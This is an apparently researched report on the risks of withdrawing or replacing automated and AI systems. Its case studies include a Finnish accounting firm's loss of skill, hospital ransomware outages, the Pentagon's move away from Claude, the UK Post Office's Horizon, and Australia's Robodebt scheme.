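An organisation that withdraws an AI system needs skilled staff, usable records and people who know every step the system carried out. A Finnish accounting firm discovered this after it stopped using specialist software in 2015. The software was much simpler than today's AI, but it had taken over work that once required an expert. Researchers interviewed the accountants who had to take that work back.

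### An accounting firm that lost a step

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gave the first account of the case. The firm had almost 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies, including energy companies with complicated holdings of buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the loss in value of these fixed assets over several years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax, and someone has to track the difference.

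Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The company writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, but the tax rules let it deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year. The two figures differ by €15,000 in the first year (25,000 − 10,000) and by €8,750 in the second (18,750 − 10,000). If nobody records these differences, the books for this one machine will be wrong by €23,750 after two years.

The specialist software did all of this. Accountants entered an asset's price and chose a method of depreciation, and the software worked out both sets of figures and filled in a report identical to the tax office's form. It also drafted answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask. The 2018 paper reports that the firm used the software for over a decade, while *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a longer study by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), gives seven years, from 2008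 to 2015.

In 2015 the firm's managers decided to run everything on one general accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to calculating depreciation in Excel. They had asked to keep certain features, but they couldn't list everything the old software had been doing for them. The firm left out one function that people had described as a "luxury feature", which turned out to allocate the differences between accounts and tax.

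The accountants didn't know this step needed doing, so nobody did it by hand. They kept producing balance sheets and tax reports, so the work appeared to continue. Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients started asking why the figures didn't match. According to the 2018 paper, the differences had gone unallocated for two years, and one accountant recalled that it took a year to notice. Clients asked how they could trust the firm's other numbers.

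By then the firm had also lost its best expert, an accountant it had made responsible for knowing the software well and keeping colleagues up to date on the tax rules. The accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

The firm first bought help from the company that had supplied the old software. Its consultants traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports, and one accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. The accountants could still open old client files in the discontinued software. They copied its tax form into Excel and worked backwards from past results to learn how it had calculated them. They also studied tax law and wrote manuals for each other, and managers made outside courses compulsory. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, roughly two years after the change.

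One of the accountants had never managed fixed assets without the software, so she was learning to do it for the first time rather than recovering an old skill. Another had mainly done general accounting before the change and afterwards spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked.

The evidence comes from one firm, and only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems. The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, four of whom had lost skills themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants while the software was running, so the researchers relied on what people remembered. The accountants wanted their automation back, which may have led them to exaggerate how hard the manual work was. The missing allocations are stronger evidence, because outsiders spotted the mismatches.

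The case also involved two separate failures, since the accountants had lost skills and the managers had removed the old software without finding out what it did. Even excellent accountants could have missed a step that had been automatic for years. With a complete list of the software's functions, the firm would at least have known what its accountants had to relearn.

### Why the loss stayed hidden

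Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss of skill to causes that reinforce one another. Managing fixed assets was tedious and difficult. Accountants could make it easier by practising until they were quick, which took a long time, or by letting the software do it, which helped at once. The more they relied on the software, the less they worried about the work and the less attention they paid to it.

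The accountants stopped following what the software was doing with the figures. They also stopped keeping up with tax rules, and one recalled tuning out during training because the software would take care of any changes. They stopped checking the results too, and one accountant pasted the software's suggested answers straight into replies to the tax agency. As their skills faded, working without the software became harder, which gave them another reason to rely on it.

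The software saved time and seemed to cause no problems, so managers also saw little reason to insist on training. They encouraged most accountants to attend courses but did not require it, and never tested what the accountants knew. The firm's policy for maintaining skills depended on one person.

The software was so reliable that the accountants discovered what they had forgotten only when it was gone. Before the firm had it, the tax office often queried errors in the firm's reports, which reminded the accountants of what they didn't know. Those queries almost stopped once the software was producing the reports. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously so that operators would notice, but this software hardly failed at all.

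The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think having the explanations available may even have made people more comfortable relying on the software. An AI system that explains its decisions could have the same effect on caseworkers, unless their managers make them use the explanations.

The explanation fits what the accountants said in interviews, but the researchers built it from those interviews and did not measure how strongly any cause affected another. It resembles Huang and Vishnoi's model, in which less practice leads to more reliance. Unlike in the model's worst outcome, people at the firm regained skill once they had to do the work themselves.

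### Hospitals cut off from their computers

Ransomware attacks show the opposite situation, in which staff still have their skills but lose their systems and records. The attackers use malicious software to lock an organisation out of its computers until it pays. KFF Health News' *What One Hospital’s Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* describes an attack in October 2021 on Johnson Memorial, a health system in Indiana. The attackers demanded that it pay $3 million within days.

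*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) examines 74 attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It uses claims from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to compare attacked hospitals with others in the same state. The comparison group excludes neighbouring hospitals because they might have taken in displaced patients.

In the first week of an attack, patient numbers fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the type of care, and recovered within two to three weeks. Ambulance arrivals fell by 26%. Outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44%, since even experienced radiologists can't read scans they can't open. Some hospitals switched to paper. During an attack in 2022, emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for.

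People who were already in hospital when a ransomware attack began were more likely to die there. The increase was 0.77 percentage points compared with other hospitals in the same state, and 1.2 points compared with hospitals that were attacked later. That is one extra death for every 83 to 130 such patients. The smaller estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The relative increase was 34% to 38%, according to the abstract of the published version, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the earlier version, the increase was larger in the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care.

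McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, or in readmissions. Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and deaths there did not rise on average. But an average can hide harm to the few patients who need treatment within minutes. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a study by Pham and colleagues of cardiac arrests outside hospital. At hospitals near one under attack, the share of these patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. A rate of 4.5% could mean one survivor in 22, so the number of patients may have been small.

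Recovery can take weeks. Medical Xpress (2024) reported on eight attacks that disrupted 15 California hospitals between 2014 and 2020. Emergency visits fell by 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, so an estimate of the damage based on the first week alone would have been too low. Visits took up to eight weeks to return to normal.

Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that daily admissions at infected English hospitals fell by about 6% during the week of the May 2017 attack. Total activity across the health service did not change significantly.

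Withdrawing an AI system would usually be less disruptive than this, because the hospital would keep its records and scanners. But the hospitals in these studies still employed doctors and nurses who knew how to treat patients, so their patient numbers fell by only about a fifth in the first week. The invented benefits office would lose 76% of its capacity on the day it withdrew its AI, because it had let most of its caseworkers go.

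### Programmers without ChatGPT

Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky studied how the block affected 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they found no overall change in the output of experienced programmers, apart from minor slowdowns in simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code during the block.

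The result is encouraging for anyone planning a withdrawal, but it is weak evidence about dependency today. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so hardly anyone had had time to lose a skill or build a working routine around it. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that the study compared only the four days before the block with the four days after. Programmers could have spent those four days finishing work they had already planned. Some may also have got around the block or used another AI tool.

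Frequent users described a harder time in a small study three years later. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten people in South Korea, most of them students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants found web searches laborious and misjudged how long tasks would take. Several accepted lower standards in their writing or put work off until the study ended. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

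Some participants also found that they understood their work better, and two said that asking people for help was more useful than asking an AI. The researchers did not measure how much participants produced and had no comparison group. They also chose people who depended heavily on language models, so the results don't describe the average office worker.

### When AI services go down

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026. At companies that make general-purpose models, 709 of these incidents were disruptions that could affect programmers and lasted between one and 24 hours. They totalled about 2,590 hours, an average of 3.6 hours each.

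Wu used the register to study people who write automatic trading programs for Ethereum, a public network for cryptocurrency and other digital assets. The network records when someone releases a new program and when existing programs trade, so its records distinguish work people were still doing from work they had already turned into ordinary software.

On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, about a third fewer accounts than usual released a new trading program. The number was also a third below normal two days later, and rebounded on the third day. This suggests that most of the work was delayed rather than lost. However, the 95% confidence interval for the first day's fall is wide, from 6% to 54% in a version that also accounts for failures at cloud computing companies.

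Programs already in use kept trading. On Base, a related network, 26 million trades that exploited price differences continued at their normal rate during outages, give or take 3%. These programs have to react within milliseconds, so they can't wait several seconds for a language model to answer. Any AI help came earlier, when developers were writing the code.

The network doesn't show who uses AI, so Wu inferred it from the timing. When the analysis covered only outages well separated from one another, the fall in new programs was 17% and could easily have been due to chance. One type of trade, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, was also well below normal during outages, but the drop didn't match when the outages started and ended, and Wu doesn't explain it.

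The result supports using AI to write ordinary software for a fallback, such as an income checker for the benefits office, but someone would still have to update it. The Finnish firm's old software had to be updated every year as tax rules changed, and its supplier had made all the updates. If a benefits office had no programmers who understood the code, its fallback could stop working correctly the next time the law changed.

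People can also retain what they learned from AI during an outage, as the call-centre workers did when they stayed faster without their assistant. They had used it for only several months, and most had presumably dealt with customers before they had it. Someone who had always worked with an assistant might not do as well.

A longer interruption came in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had been using it with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 throughout. The Fable users submitted an average of 5.0 code changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the model's release and 5.2 after it came back. The share of changes that a project accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

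That share could hardly have changed much, because projects accepted more than 90% of changes. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the programmers themselves had approved 95% of those accepted. The study also can't show whether they could have worked without AI, since three-quarters of their changes during the suspension were marked as made with help from Opus 4.8.

### Notice, length and what was left

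The interruptions differed in how much warning people had and what they still had to work with.

| | Notice | Length of the loss | What people still had | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish accounting firm | Planned | Permanent | Old client files, the former supplier | Skills clearly improving after about two years |
| Hospitals under attack | None | Temporary | Skilled staff, neighbouring hospitals | Patient numbers normal after two to eight weeks |
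| Authors of trading programs | None | Hours | Their existing programs, other AI suppliers | New releases rebounded on the third day |
| Diary participants | Planned | Four days | Search engines, colleagues | Not measured |

The slowest recovery followed a planned withdrawal. The accounting firm could set the date, but its managers used the time beforehand to choose a new system, not to find out what the old one did. The hospitals had no warning and recovered much sooner. However, they got their systems back and the accountants never did, so the difference doesn't show that notice is useless. None of these studies compares a planned and a sudden withdrawal of the same system for the same length of time.

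The length of an outage matters partly because people can postpone work. Participants in the diary study knew they would have their AI back after four days, and some simply waited. People who write trading programs seem to have caught up within days. An organisation that withdraws a system for good can't wait for it to return, so a short outage makes the organisation look better prepared than it is.

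The benefits office could get through every outage in a year without trouble and still be unable to manage without its AI. A one-day outage would leave 60 urgent claims for the next morning. Once the system was back, the office could deal with those first, and no urgent claimant would wait more than an extra day. If the office withdrew the system for good, it would exceed its five-day limit for urgent claims after 20 working days.

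The accounting firm's recovery suggests what an organisation should have ready, although the firm tried all its measures at once, so nobody can tell which helped most. The accountants could reconstruct the software's calculations from old client files because the software applied fixed rules, and the same figures always led to the same result. A language model's past decisions would be harder to learn from, since there may be no consistent rule behind them. The benefits office would do better to keep examples of claims that experienced caseworkers had decided, with their reasons.

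Written procedures would probably have helped too, but the firm wrote its manuals only after the errors came to light, when the people writing them were still learning the work. If it had asked its expert to write them while the old software was in use, it would have depended less on one person staying. The firm still had a few experienced people, including the head of the department, who was highly skilled at managing fixed assets and was surprised to find that her accountants were not. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest comparing similar firms that used the same software, some of which later gave it up. That comparison could also test whether firms with manuals or more experienced staff recovered faster.

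Outside help mattered to both the accounting firm and the hospitals, but an organisation can't always count on it. The firm could hire its former supplier's consultants because the supplier was still in business and willing to help. A customer whose supplier had gone bankrupt, or had cut it off in a dispute, would have to find the expertise elsewhere. The attacked hospitals could send patients to neighbouring hospitals whose computers still worked. But if a fault in a widely used AI system forced every hospital in a region to withdraw it on the same day, the neighbours would be short of capacity too.

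## Whether one supplier or system can be replaced by another

An organisation that loses an AI system will usually look for another before it considers working without AI. Replacing a system can be slow even when other companies are willing to supply one. The Pentagon missed its deadline by weeks when it replaced Anthropic's Claude with models from several other companies in 2026. The UK Post Office has been trying since the mid-2010s to replace Horizon, the accounting system in its branches, and still depends on it.

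### Seven months to replace Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. According to Scientific American, Pentagon staff used Claude mainly to summarise information, and it had no control over weapons. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government uses.

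Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier's restrictions could make operations fail. It issued two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A San Francisco judge ruled in August that one was unlawful retaliation, but Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

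On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the order to stop using Claude within six months, by 27 August. The day after the order, the United States went to war with Iran. Rosen, in a comment published by Oxford University, notes reports that the Pentagon was relying extensively on Claude in that war. The formal notice to Anthropic followed on 5 March (Toropin, 2026). Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI signed a deal to supply classified networks, so the Pentagon had another supplier under contract almost from the start.

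Progress was slow at first. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Two days later, a Reuters report in Air Force Times said some users were stalling and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline.

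The same report gave two estimates for recertification, the process of approving a changed system for military use. One contractor said it could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, which would have meant the work finished in 2027.

In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August, four days after the deadline, officials announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters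 that about 90% of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The interview was 45 days after the deadline, or 36 days if the six months ran from the formal notice. The last systems may have moved some time before the interview, but Michael's figures show that the work was unfinished when the six months ended.

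The Pentagon was late by its own timetable but much faster than Saunders had expected, perhaps mainly because officials were fast-tracking the move. How long a security review takes depends partly on how many people an institution assigns to it and how much risk it accepts. Nobody has published enough detail to tell whether the Pentagon did the same checks faster or did fewer of them.

### Had Maven really moved?

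Michael also said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven around the end of that month. This disagreement matters more than a difference of a few percentage points elsewhere, because Maven was the most sensitive of the systems reported to contain Claude.

Both accounts could be partly true. Sankar said that people who build AI applications in Maven choose which models they use. Palantir could therefore have made other models the default months earlier while some applications kept sending requests to Claude. Michael may have counted that as finished, while someone who still saw Claude's answers would not have. The 90% figure is also ambiguous, because it could refer to systems, users or requests. Maven's records of which model answered each request would settle the question, but they aren't public.

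Sankar said the change had no operational impact, but he has good reason to want people to believe that. Palantir holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, and he said in the same interview that customers' ability to choose and switch models was driving the company's commercial growth. A difficult change at its best-known customer would have undermined that sales pitch. Michael, who also had an interest in the change going smoothly, said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either.

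Users and contractors gave a different account in March. One contractor called Claude the best model available and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Excel. These people were anonymous and were describing the first weeks of the change, which were probably the most difficult. The models also improved between March and September, so the later users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude.

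Neither side has published any measurements. A fair test would give the old and new systems the same past intelligence questions, with known answers, and compare their errors and the time analysts needed. Without such a test, "no operational impact" may mean only that nobody noticed an operation going wrong, not that error rates stayed the same.

### Changing the model was the quick part

Someone close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple, and the magazine put the time needed at minutes. Work on everything around the model took up most of the seven months.

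Prompts, the written instructions for a model, often need changes for a new model. Suppose a prompt tells Claude to read a report and return only a list of vehicles. Another model might put a polite sentence before the list, and the program that reads the list might then fail. Maven contained many prompts and workflows (chains of automated steps) that developers had built using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. If a team had 200 prompts and each took half a day to test and correct, that work alone would take one person 100 working days.

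The new model also needs access to the same data, so technicians have to disconnect each link between the old model and a database, then set up a new one with the right permissions. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which couldn't connect to an inbox and didn't let users build agents. This is one person's guess, but it suggests that a good model with poor connections may be a bad replacement for a well-connected one.

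Security approval was probably the slowest step. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that software changes there can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Reviewers have reason to be careful, since a new model on a classified network might leak information or give dangerous advice in untested situations.

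Users' habits take time to change too. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which kinds of answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Those who knew Claude best would have the most habits to change. For example, a user might have learned that Claude was reliable with dates but often wrong about place names. If the new model had the opposite weakness, the user would spend time checking names and miss wrong dates.

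A Pentagon technologist said some staff were putting off the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Each new workflow added to what someone would later have to move.

### The Pentagon still had AI throughout

All of this concerns replacing one AI supplier or system with another, so it is little evidence of whether the Pentagon could work without AI. The only evidence of that comes from the staff who went back to Excel, and nobody reported how much work they completed or how long they kept doing it by hand.

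The Pentagon also kept Claude until the other models were ready. If Anthropic had cut off the service when it received the formal notice on 5 March, the military would have lost it in the middle of a war and, by Stanley's estimate, could not have started installing a replacement for more than a month. The government seems to have seen this danger. In June, a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on without prior approval, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Such a rule may deter a supplier from leaving, but it can't keep a bankrupt supplier running, and it doesn't help if the model turns out to have a dangerous fault.

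The case is therefore mixed evidence that one model can replace another. Several models could replace the old one, and the Pentagon moved a large organisation onto them in wartime. But it couldn't switch within six months, even though it had a second supplier under contract from the beginning. Missing the deadline did little visible harm only because the old system kept working. An organisation that had to switch off a faulty model the same day would have needed the replacement connected, approved and familiar to its users beforehand.

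The Pentagon has also become more dependent on Maven itself. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. Each tool that moves onto the platform makes it more useful to the next group of users, much as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. The Pentagon can now change the model inside Maven more easily than it could in February, but leaving Palantir would mean finding substitutes for all the systems Maven has replaced, and their former users may have forgotten how they worked.

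### Horizon, the system the Post Office could not leave

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system supplied by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon recorded sales and cash, and its faults could make money appear to be missing. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, in cases that involved Horizon's figures. The Post Office insisted for years that the system was reliable. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

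The Post Office had started trying to replace Horizon before that ruling. In the mid-2010s it hired IBM to build a replacement, then dropped the project. It later tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud, gave up, and wrote off about £31 million. It also began to build its own system, New Branch IT, originally budgeted at about £180 million and due in 2025. By 2024 the estimated cost had passed £1 billion and the finish date had slipped towards 2030. The Post Office then abandoned the in-house system and decided to look for existing software to buy. Meanwhile it has repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract, most recently into 2027.

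Replacing Horizon is difficult partly because branches have to stay open. They take bank deposits, pay out benefits, post parcels and sell foreign currency, and each service connects Horizon to another organisation's computers. A new system has to handle all of these on its first day in a branch, or staff have to run two systems side by side. The Post Office also has to transfer every account balance correctly, because after what happened with Horizon, nobody running a branch would accept an unexplained shortfall from the new system.

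Since 2019, the owner, the government and the public have all wanted Horizon gone, but the Post Office has kept paying for it because it has nothing ready to put in its place. Defenders of the view that failed AI gets withdrawn when it must be could argue that the earlier delay is different, because the Post Office spent most of the years up to 2019 denying the failure. They could add that the judge found the version in use by then much more reliable than the earlier ones, which made it less urgent to remove. The case also fits the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor described in steamboats and mines. The people who went to prison had no say in whether the Post Office kept the system, and for a long time their losses cost the Post Office very little.

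### A radio network that earned money from delay

Britain has had similar trouble replacing Airwave, the radio network its police, fire and ambulance services have used since the early 2000s. In 2015 the Home Office, the interior ministry, signed contracts for a replacement, the Emergency Services Network, which would run over a commercial mobile network. It planned to switch Airwave off at the end of 2019. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2023 that the Home Office had spent about £2 billion on the new network. The emergency services were still using Airwave, and the Home Office no longer planned to switch it off before 2029.

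Motorola, an American communications company, bought the old network, Airwave, in early 2016, shortly after the Home Office decided to replace it. At the time, Motorola also had a contract to build part of the new network, so the Home Office was relying on Motorola to help replace a network that Motorola owned. Each year of delay brought Motorola another year of income from Airwave. That doesn't prove that Motorola caused any delay, and the project also had serious technical problems, such as getting mobile phones to do what emergency radios do.

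The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, concluded in April 2023 that Airwave was charging about £200 million a year more than it could have in a competitive market. Police forces couldn't refuse to pay because they needed radios while they waited for something better. The CMA imposed a price cap from August 2023. By its estimate, Airwave overcharged by about £700 million in the three and a half years between the planned switch-off and the cap. Motorola has since left the replacement project, and IBM has taken over its part.

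Horizon and Airwave are both much older than any language model, and their owners had to replace equipment or software across the whole country. Changing a rented AI model is a smaller job, so the two systems are a better guide to what could happen once an AI system has been in place for fifteen years and dozens of other systems depend on it. They are also extreme cases, and thousands of organisations have replaced old software without making the news.

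### How contracts, formats and fees hold customers

Contract terms can make a supplier hard to replace. Suppose a supplier gives a discount to customers who commit to spending £1 million a year for three years. After the first year, a customer finds another supplier that would do the same work for £700,000 a year. Staying for the remaining two years costs £2 million. Leaving costs £3.4 million, because the customer still owes the £2 million and also has to pay the new supplier £1.4 million. Even if the new supplier worked for free, the customer would still pay £2 million and have the trouble of moving, so it would have no financial reason to switch.

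Data formats can also make a supplier hard to replace. A supplier may store records in a form that only its own software can read, or export them without the links between them. A benefits office might get back its claims and letters with no way to tell which letter belongs to which claim. Fine-tuning, in which a supplier trains its model further on a customer's examples, creates a newer version of this problem. The customer can keep the examples but usually can't take the trained model. Another supplier would have to repeat the training on a different model, and the results might differ.

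Many cloud companies have also charged customers for moving data out of their systems. At 9 cents a gigabyte, a benefits office with 50 terabytes of records would pay $4,500 to leave, which is less than a programmer's monthly pay in many countries. A hospital group with 10 petabytes of scans would pay $900,000. These fees are therefore a serious barrier only for some customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all announced in 2024 that they would waive them for customers who were leaving altogether.

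In its 2025 inquiry into cloud computing, the CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied, so the figure alone doesn't measure lock-in. But it means very few organisations have recent practice at switching, and a supplier can safely assume most of its customers will still be there next year.

### What the EU Data Act changes

The European Union's Data Act has set rules for leaving a cloud supplier since 12 September 2025. They cover storage, computing power and software that customers rent over the internet. They will often cover a language model rented this way, though it fits the legal definition less clearly than ordinary file storage.

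A customer has to give at most two months' notice to leave. The supplier then has 30 days to complete the move, and has to keep the service running and help with the transfer while it does so. If 30 days is technically impossible, the supplier has to explain why and can take up to seven months. Afterwards the customer has at least 30 days to collect its data. A normal exit should therefore take about three months, and a difficult one up to nine.

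| What makes leaving hard | What the Data Act does |
|---|---|
| Long notice periods | Limits notice to two months |
| Fees for switching | Limits them to the supplier's costs, and bans them from 12 January 2027 |
| Data that only one supplier's software can read | Requires export in a common, machine-readable format |
| Penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early | Does not ban them |
| Prompts and workflows built for one model | Lets customers take their own data, but they have to do the rebuilding |
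| Security approval and users' habits | Nothing |

In the example of the three-year commitment, a ban on switching fees would save the customer the cost of moving its data. But the gap on early-termination penalties means the customer might still owe most of the £2 million. Courts and regulators will have to decide how large a penalty can be before it counts as a barrier to switching. Suppliers also don't have to hand over their trade secrets, so they can probably withhold the inner workings of a fine-tuned model.

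The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal loosened the switching duties for customised services and smaller suppliers under contracts dated 12 September 2025 or earlier, but kept the ban on switching fees. The suppliers that would benefit argued that they had priced old contracts on the assumption that customers would stay to the end. But customers find customised services the hardest to leave, so the exemption would remove protection where they most need it. An organisation with an older contract has to check which version of the rules applies.

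The Data Act mostly speeds up the supplier's part of the exit. At the Pentagon, the slow parts were on the customer's side, and a similar law would not have shortened a security review or helped analysts learn a new model's weaknesses. The Act also protects customers who choose to leave, but it doesn't require a supplier to keep a product available for those who want to stay, as Cursor's users did when OpenAI decided to cut Cursor off. Banks and insurers face separate, stricter requirements to plan for a supplier withdrawing its product.

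### Does AI make migration cheap?

AI speeds up the rewriting of code. Airbnb reported in 2025 that it had used language models to convert nearly 3,500 test files from one programming tool to another in six weeks, which its engineers had expected to take a year and a half by hand. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 code migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model wrote about 70% of the edits, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations. Coding models have improved a great deal since then.

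The two companies' results differ because they measured different things. Airbnb's job was highly repetitive, and its files were themselves tests, so engineers could see at once whether a converted file still worked. Google's estimate covered more of the process, including the time people spent reviewing the changes. Both companies compared the result with their own guess at how long the job would have taken without AI, and such guesses can be wrong by a lot.

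Narayanan's point that AI speeds up only the coding applies to a job like the Pentagon's. Suppose a migration needs 78 weeks of coding, as Airbnb's engineers expected, followed by 52 weeks of certification, the lower end of Saunders's estimate. With AI, the total would fall from 130 weeks to 58, of which 52 would be certification. That is still a large saving, and it might make a hopeless project reasonable.

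The Pentagon's own move is a rough test of whether strong coding models make migration quick. The work took more than seven months, even though the Pentagon's suppliers had excellent coding models. A strong model therefore does not reduce a migration to a few days when an institution has to approve the result. Nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI, so we can't tell how much time the models saved.

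AI can also create more work for a future migration. Pentagon developers were frustrated in March because they stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Before AI, an office might have built three or four automated workflows a year because each took a programmer weeks. If its staff can now build one in an afternoon, it could have hundreds within a year, many undocumented and known only to the person who made them. A migration tool that worked ten times as fast would save no time overall if the office had ten times as many workflows to move.

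The case for cheap migration is probably strongest for old software with fixed rules. A model can read millions of lines of code that no current employee understands and describe what each part does. The Finnish accounting firm might have discovered this way that its old software was allocating the differences between accounts and tax. An organisation can then run the old and new systems on the same transactions and compare every result. Someone still has to decide which system is right when they disagree. If a retailer handles two million transactions a day and the systems disagree on one in 10,000, somebody has to look into 200 cases a day, and some will turn out to be mistakes the old system has been making for years.

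The work is harder when one language model replaces another, because no fixed rule determines the right answer. If the invented benefits office tried out a new supplier and the two models disagreed on 5% of its 1,000 daily claims, caseworkers would have to decide 50 claims a day by hand to find out which model was better. At eight claims a day each, that would take six or seven of the remaining 30 caseworkers, and each would need to be able to decide a claim alone.

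## Whether organisations reverse automation that fails

The Post Office wants to stop using Horizon but hasn't managed to. Other organisations could have dropped a faulty system within days but kept using it for months or years. One hypothesis is that companies reverse failed automation quickly because unhappy customers cost them money and they can hire people to do the work again, while government agencies reverse it slowly because the people they harm have little power and the agencies don't bear the cost.

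Reversals can also be full or partial. In a full reversal, the organisation stops using the system for the task. In a partial one, it keeps most of the automation but hires some people or switches off one function.

### Three benefits systems

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for identifying welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared this with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income. The method was simple arithmetic, not AI, but the department still had to decide when to stop using it.

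Australia's robodebt scheme drew warnings before it started. In 2014 an assistant director was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with legal or outside experts, according to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department began a pilot in April 2015 anyway. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator APRA's summary of the later inquiry.

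Lawyers also warned the government. Lawyers Weekly reports that the Department of Social Services received outside legal advice in August 2018 suggesting the government might be taking money unlawfully on a massive scale, but did not urgently pass the advice on to the department running the scheme. In March 2019 a government solicitor said that Madeleine Masterton, who was challenging a A$40,000 debt in court, had a "very good" chance of winning. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department running the scheme dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling, and kept the scheme going for another eight months. In September the Solicitor-General advised that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis, and in November that department stopped raising them.

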